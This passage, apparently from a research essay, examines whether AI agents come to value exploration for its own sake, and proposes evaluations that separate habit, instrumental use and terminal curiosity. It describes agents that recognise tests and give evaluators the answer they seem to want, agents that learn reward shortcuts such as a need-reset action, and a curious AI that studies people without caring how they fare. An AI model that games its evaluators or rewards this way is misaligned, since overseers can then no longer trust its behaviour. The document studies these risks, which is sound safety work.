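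Imitation is harder to remove. People in stories tend to open locked doors, and a model trained on those stories may imitate them when it finds an unopened file. One check is to describe the agent as a cautious archivist in some runs and as an explorer in others. If its choice changes with the description, the choice is probably part of the role. Dull labels and contents also help, because they give the model less of a story to continue.

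A source that is new to the conversation may still have appeared in the model's training data. Any of the models tested on *Little Alchemy 2* might have been trained on its recipes, and a famous dataset or a popular puzzle would have the same problem. Freshly generated rules mostly avoid this. The zero-exposure condition provides a check, because an agent that predicts the first row of a "new" source better than chance already has information about it.

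Finally, the agent may recognise the test. A choice between two pointless sources looks like a psychology experiment, and a model trained on accounts of such experiments may give the answer the researcher seems to want. Evaluators can hide some of the choices in ordinary work, for example by letting an agent open one more folder after it finishes a filing job and before it reports back. They can also search its reasoning for mentions of a test, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If the preference appears in the obvious experiment and not during ordinary work, the agent was probably responding to what the researcher seemed to want.

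## From exploratory behaviour to exploratory goals

An agent that opens the new source during ordinary work as well as in the experiment, and gives something up to do it, has a real preference for novelty. But it may still explore only because exploring serves its other ends. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) uses the psychologists' definition of intrinsically motivated behaviour as something people do for its own sake rather than to solve a particular practical problem. The paper adds that what we learn this way is essential for becoming competent. Play can therefore help a child become competent even if the child isn't playing for that reason.

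An agent can explore a great deal without having exploration as a terminal goal, which would require valuing it for its own sake. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes language models as collections of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence a model's actions and gain or lose influence during training. A pattern as simple as "if a file is unopened, open it" would make an agent explore, even if nothing in the agent represented knowledge as worth having.

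An agent could acquire exploration as a terminal goal from an explicit curiosity reward, from task rewards in environments where exploring improves performance, or from imitating curious people.

### An explicit curiosity reward

Designers usually add the curiosity reward to the task reward:

r = r_task + η · r_curiosity,

where η sets the weight of curiosity and can shrink during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never fades can pull the trained agent away from the best solution to its task. For example, suppose a direct path earns 1 point, while a detour past a flickering screen earns 0.9 points and a curiosity reward of 0.3. With η at 0.5, the detour is worth 1.05, and an agent rewarded for surprisal will take it forever.

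Even this agent may not value discovery. It may have a habit of taking the detour, it may seek whatever raises its reward, or it may want to know what the screen will show. All three produce the same path during training. They could lead to different behaviour when η falls to zero, since continued training on the task alone would tend to remove a habit that loses 0.1 points per trip. The timing of that change therefore matters, and designers mostly choose it by hand. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using evolutionary search to find how the balance between the two rewards should shift.

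### Task rewards where exploring pays

Agents can also learn to explore without any curiosity reward. Rentschler and Roberts trained agents with no exploration bonus, both on slot machines and on a small grid with holes and a goal, where reaching the goal sooner earned more. The grid agents scored 0.67 when each map lasted 30 episodes on average, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that always wins scores 1. They scored −0.05 when every episode brought a new map. Training that counted only the current episode's reward lowered the score on the longer-lasting maps to 0.41, so the later benefits of information contributed to the result in this task.

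In some runs, an agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, which is what an agent that explored only as a means to reach the goal would do.

An agent that explores as a means to reward could nevertheless come to value exploring for its own sake if exploring was rarely useless in training. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points whenever it explores and gains 1 point if the information is useful. One agent always explores, and another explores only when the information will be useful. If it is useful in half of the training episodes, they average 0.40 and 0.45 points. If it is useful in 95% of them, they average 0.85 and 0.855, so training hardly favours the more selective agent. An evaluator should therefore check how often exploring produced nothing useful during training.

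Evolution can turn a means into an end more directly, by selecting what an animal finds rewarding. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) formalised this idea in a two-level framework. An agent learns to maximise a reward function during its life, while an outer search picks the reward function whose agents do best by a separate measure of fitness. In one experiment, fitness came from food in boxes, but no food appeared during the first half of an agent's life. The best reward functions still made opening boxes rewarding in itself, although it contributed to fitness only as a means of getting food. The agents therefore played with empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived.

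In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. A reward's position depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Eating would be near the extrinsic end and play near the intrinsic end.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, recently ran a search of this kind. Agents in small grid worlds had four needs, which they satisfied by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, or operating a door or box. If hₖ is the level of need k and wₖ its weight, the agent's total drive is

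V = Σ wₖ · hₖ²,

and its intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in V. The search chose the weights, how much each event relieved its need and how fast the need returned, judging each combination by how well agents learned two tasks. On a third task, which the search had never used, the winning reward beat both the task reward alone and a standard novelty bonus. But agents with the winning reward solved that task in only 4 of 20 runs. A reward that Metoyer had partly tailored to the task solved it in all 20.

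Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that instantly set every need to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode gave the agent a reward of 0.64, the maximum total intrinsic reward for an episode. Average success over training fell from 83% to 14%, which was worse than with no intrinsic reward. The search had found a reward that helped agents learn by reinforcing exploratory events, but it had not produced agents that pursued those events when they could get the same reward another way.

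Language-model training usually has no outer search over drives, so a drive would have to form within the model as its weights change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, because tricks that work in only one environment get less practice. If 1,000 training episodes all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 1,000 episodes of practice. If the episodes are spread evenly over 50 environments, each local trick gets 20, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets 1,000.

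Gathering information before acting also works in many environments, so varied training might favour it. This is an inference from the framework, and it leaves open whether the agent would value exploration for itself or only use it as a strategy. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis about reward-seeking. In its discussion, one reader points out that arithmetic also generalises well. That does not show that a model trained on many kinds of sums wants to add.

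The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader rewarded one behaviour and some other authority wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the effect.

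### Imitating curious people

A model that learns from human text could copy curiosity directly, without an earlier period in which exploring helped it. People write about crosswords, dead languages and distant galaxies, often while saying they don't care whether the knowledge is useful. Developers may also reinforce curiosity deliberately. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was training Claude to have traits such as curiosity.

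But the same text also describes bored, cautious and incurious people, and a model can imitate them too. Curiosity that depends on the assigned role could still matter in practice, because a developer who gives an agent the same character in every conversation will get the same behaviour in most of them.

### Does intelligence lead to curiosity?

People sometimes argue that any sufficiently intelligent AI would be curious, because an agent that never investigated anything would fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence. A convergent trait is one that agents with very different aims would all end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that investigating new things is convergent, but not that enjoying it or valuing it is, because an agent can calculate the value of information:

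value of information = expected result of the best choice after learning the answer − expected result of the best choice now.

For example, suppose two roads lead home, one of them is blocked, and taking the blocked one adds 20 minutes. The driver thinks there is a 60% chance that the motorway is blocked. Without checking, the driver takes the other road and loses 8 minutes on average, so a traffic report is worth up to 8 minutes, even to a driver with no interest in traffic. If only one road leads home, the report is worth nothing to that driver.

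Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could decide what to investigate without feeling curious, even if it can't calculate the use of a discovery before making it. It could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to lead to useful discoveries. It could then examine every strange noise, but dig for treasure under discoloured ground only when digging is easy, without enjoying either. They compare adding a feeling of curiosity to such an agent with taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You already open them whenever you need to get into a car, and the pill might only distract you.

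They apply the same reasoning to novelty. An agent that wanted the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years trying new ones. Once it no longer expected to find a better one, it would eat the best one it had found over and over without getting bored.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may absorb some instrumental strategies into their terminal values, as humans did. They also allow that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information, though they expect these to differ from human curiosity.

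They also suggest that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is less convincing if the drive is terminal. By their own account, an agent that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. An agent that valued discovery for its own sake would likewise refuse to become one that sought only useful information. It would willingly replace the drive only if it valued the drive as a means to something else.

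The best reply to the main argument is that real learners can't calculate the exact value of information, because they would have to consider every possible answer and every later decision that the answer might affect. Even their current beliefs may be too many to list, since ten variables can form about 4.2 quintillion different networks of cause and effect without loops. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, note that even calculating the probability of each causal link takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They describe proposals that people consider only a few plausible hypotheses at a time. They also treat curiosity as an adaptation to an open-ended world, in which no one can list in advance what might happen.

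A bounded learner therefore needs a shortcut, and finding it rewarding to reduce uncertainty is one that takes little computation. In the earlier example, where information is useful 95% of the time, exploring selectively gains only 0.005 points per episode over always exploring. If the effort of deciding whether to explore reduces the score by more than that, the agent that always explores does better.

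This reply makes a drive to explore more likely, but not inevitable, in learners like today's. A driver can check the mirrors every few seconds without caring about mirrors. An agent could likewise follow a policy of investigating anomalies that take little effort to check, and drop it if it stopped working. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee curiosity, but their argument applies less well to what a language model picks up in training, when its abilities are limited and its habits are still forming.

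### What infants have that a predictor may lack

Infants are also bounded learners, but their drive to explore may come from several things besides prediction. One is an evolved reward system. Lange and Kording cite evidence that humans and other animals process intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in highly overlapping brain circuits. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes recordings from dopamine neurons, which researchers think signal errors in predicting reward. The neurons responded more to informative cues than to uninformative ones, and the size of the difference predicted how strongly an animal preferred the informative cues. Gershman notes that this doesn't prove the neurons caused the preference. Still, infants may find information rewarding through some of the same brain circuits that make food rewarding. Next-token training includes no comparable reward.

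An infant also has a body that tires and gets hungry, and at first it can do very little except look. Looking-time experiments therefore measure curiosity when the infant gives up almost nothing by indulging it. A software agent that opens a file may be using time and money that its user wanted spent elsewhere, a trade-off that an infant in a laboratory seldom faces.

Caregivers change the trade-off too. They feed the child, bring it new things and remove dangerous ones, so the child can investigate almost anything within reach with little risk. Childhood lasts for years, and exploring during that time can bring benefits long afterwards, just as opening boxes can before the food arrives. An agent scored at the end of each training task has no such period unless its designers arrange one.

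Designers could in principle build curious machines. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving artificial environments some of the constraints that organisms face, such as limited energy, to encourage intrinsically motivated agents to develop. But infant curiosity is poor evidence that a machine trained on prediction will become curious without such additions.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

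Some people hope that a powerful AI will be curious, because it would then want to keep humans around. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who pioneered rewards for prediction error and learning progress, has argued that advanced AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least for a while. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he similarly argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a universe with humans is more interesting than one without them.

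The argument has some force. An agent that wants to learn has a reason not to destroy something it hasn't finished studying, and human societies keep producing new things to study. The agent would probably run out of new things to learn sooner on a lifeless planet.

But an agent can want to study people without caring how they fare. Wars, epidemics and famines are also informative, and an experimenter often learns more by intervening than by watching. The formulas for surprisal, information gain and learning progress include no penalty for a person's suffering.

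An agent can also be interested in people without needing many of them. If it wants to estimate some average human trait, it learns less from each additional person, and studying the eight-billionth reduces its typical error by only about one part in 16 billion. People differ and affect one another, so there is more to learn from a whole society than this calculation implies. Even so, the agent might learn most of what it wanted from a small population, detailed records or simulations.

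Schmidhuber's own measure, learning progress, rewards an agent only while its predictions improve, so it would protect people only until the agent's predictions about them stopped improving. The agent would also compare humans with everything else it could study, including mathematics and artificial societies of its own design. If those offered faster progress, it would have no further reason to spare the land, energy and materials that people need.

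*Wanting to be Understood* offers a small test of whether curiosity makes agents value company. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes simulated agents that predict, with a confidence p, whether they are about to cross paths. They receive

r = 1 − p after a correct prediction, and r = pⁿ after a wrong one.

Once an agent predicts well, this reward favours situations that look predictable but can still surprise it, and another agent should provide many of those. Curiosity alone did not make the agents prefer to interact, but they did when the researchers also rewarded forms of mutual understanding, such as imitation and influence. The simulation is far too simple to predict how an AI would treat humanity, but in this case interest in surprises didn't produce even a preference for interaction.

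Finally, an agent that seeks a feeling or signal of interest may find an easier way to get it. Metoyer's agents could have kept earning their reward by exploring, but they learned to use the reset action instead. A plan to keep people safe by making them interesting to an AI would fail if the AI could make itself interested in anything.

### The danger of trying everything

Curiosity can also endanger the agent itself. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter consider agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, which means that their behaviour eventually becomes as good as that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. They prove that if the real environment meets a certain condition, roughly that the agent can't reach a state of permanently near-perfect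 reward, such an agent will with probability 1 eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that its actions no longer make a difference.

The guarantee causes the problem. In some computable environment, an action that has always been bad will start to produce excellent results tomorrow. To succeed there too, the agent has to keep trying the action forever. If the action is in fact a trap, one of those attempts will eventually be fatal.

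A simple calculation shows how hard the problem is to avoid by exploring less and less. Suppose that, from step 2 onwards, an agent tries a fatal action with probability 1/t at step t. Its chance of surviving the first n steps is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/n) = 1/n,

which is 0.1% after 1,000 steps and approaches zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the chance of surviving forever is 50%. But the expected number of attempts is then only 0.64, even over an infinite life, so if the action were harmless and later became valuable, the agent could easily never find out.

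No existing AI system offers this guarantee, and a sensible agent would give it up. In practice, an agent can't be both thorough and safe everywhere. The theorem concerns harm to the agent, not to people, but an agent powerful enough to test dangerous things could harm others as well. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose leaving exploration to a mentor instead. Their agent defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so, and in the long run it performs at least about as well as the mentor. This is closer to an infant's position than unrestricted curiosity is, since a caregiver decides which cupboards the infant can open.

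### Telling a means from an end

An agent's curiosity matters most to its users when exploring conflicts with what they want. Only terminal exploration should continue once the agent knows the information is useless. Gershman describes an experiment by Kendall (1974) that tested something close to this in pigeons. The pigeons chose between two options. One showed a white light and always delivered food. The other showed a green light when food was coming and a red light when it wasn't, and delivered food only half the time. The pigeons could do nothing with this warning, yet they preferred the second option. When the colours no longer predicted the food, they strongly preferred the option that always delivered it.

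The two conditions together make the experiment persuasive. The first shows that pigeons will give up reward for a signal that can't improve any decision, and the second shows that they aren't just attracted to coloured lights or to gambling. An evaluator could give an agent the same choice by fixing the outcome of a task, telling the agent that nothing can change it, and offering an early report in exchange for some of the agent's reward. In the control condition, the report would contain no information about the outcome.

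Even if an agent preferred the report, it might want good news rather than information. Gershman suggests that the pigeons may underestimate the value of the uncertain option and so are pleasantly surprised when the green light appears. The same theory predicts that agents avoid information when their expectations are too high. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. An agent that wants good news should therefore buy reports only when it expects them to be better than its current estimate, while an agent that wants information should buy them either way.

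An agent trained where information was nearly always useful may also keep gathering it out of habit, without having any goal, as a person reaches for a light switch during a power cut. Blocking its usual method helps test for this, because an agent with a goal should look for another way. Offering it the answer directly also helps, because this separates wanting to know from enjoying the search. The table lists the choices each motive should produce if the agent understands the situation.

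| Why the agent explores | Useless information at a price | Usual method blocked | Someone offers the finished answer | A button that gives the curiosity reward directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps with the task | Declines | Finds another way if the task needs it | Accepts if that is cheaper | Ignores it |
| Habit | May pay at first | Stops or repeats the failed method | May go on searching | Ignores it |
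| It values knowing | Pays | Finds another way | Accepts | Ignores it |
| It values the search | Pays | Finds another way | Declines | Ignores it |
| It seeks the curiosity reward | Pays if that earns the reward | Finds another way to earn the reward | Accepts only if that earns the reward | Presses it |

The hardest condition to arrange is that the agent believes the information is useless. A capable agent may suspect that a fact with no use today will have one later, and give something up to learn it for instrumental reasons. The evaluator can ask the agent why it did so, but a model trained on human text can fluently describe curiosity whether or not curiosity motivated it. Better evidence would come from varying the information's usefulness, from essential to worthless, while keeping fixed what the agent must give up to get it. If the agent's willingness to make this trade falls to zero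 as the information becomes worthless, exploration was a means to another goal. If it levels off above zero across different tasks, characters and kinds of information, a terminal goal becomes the more likely explanation.
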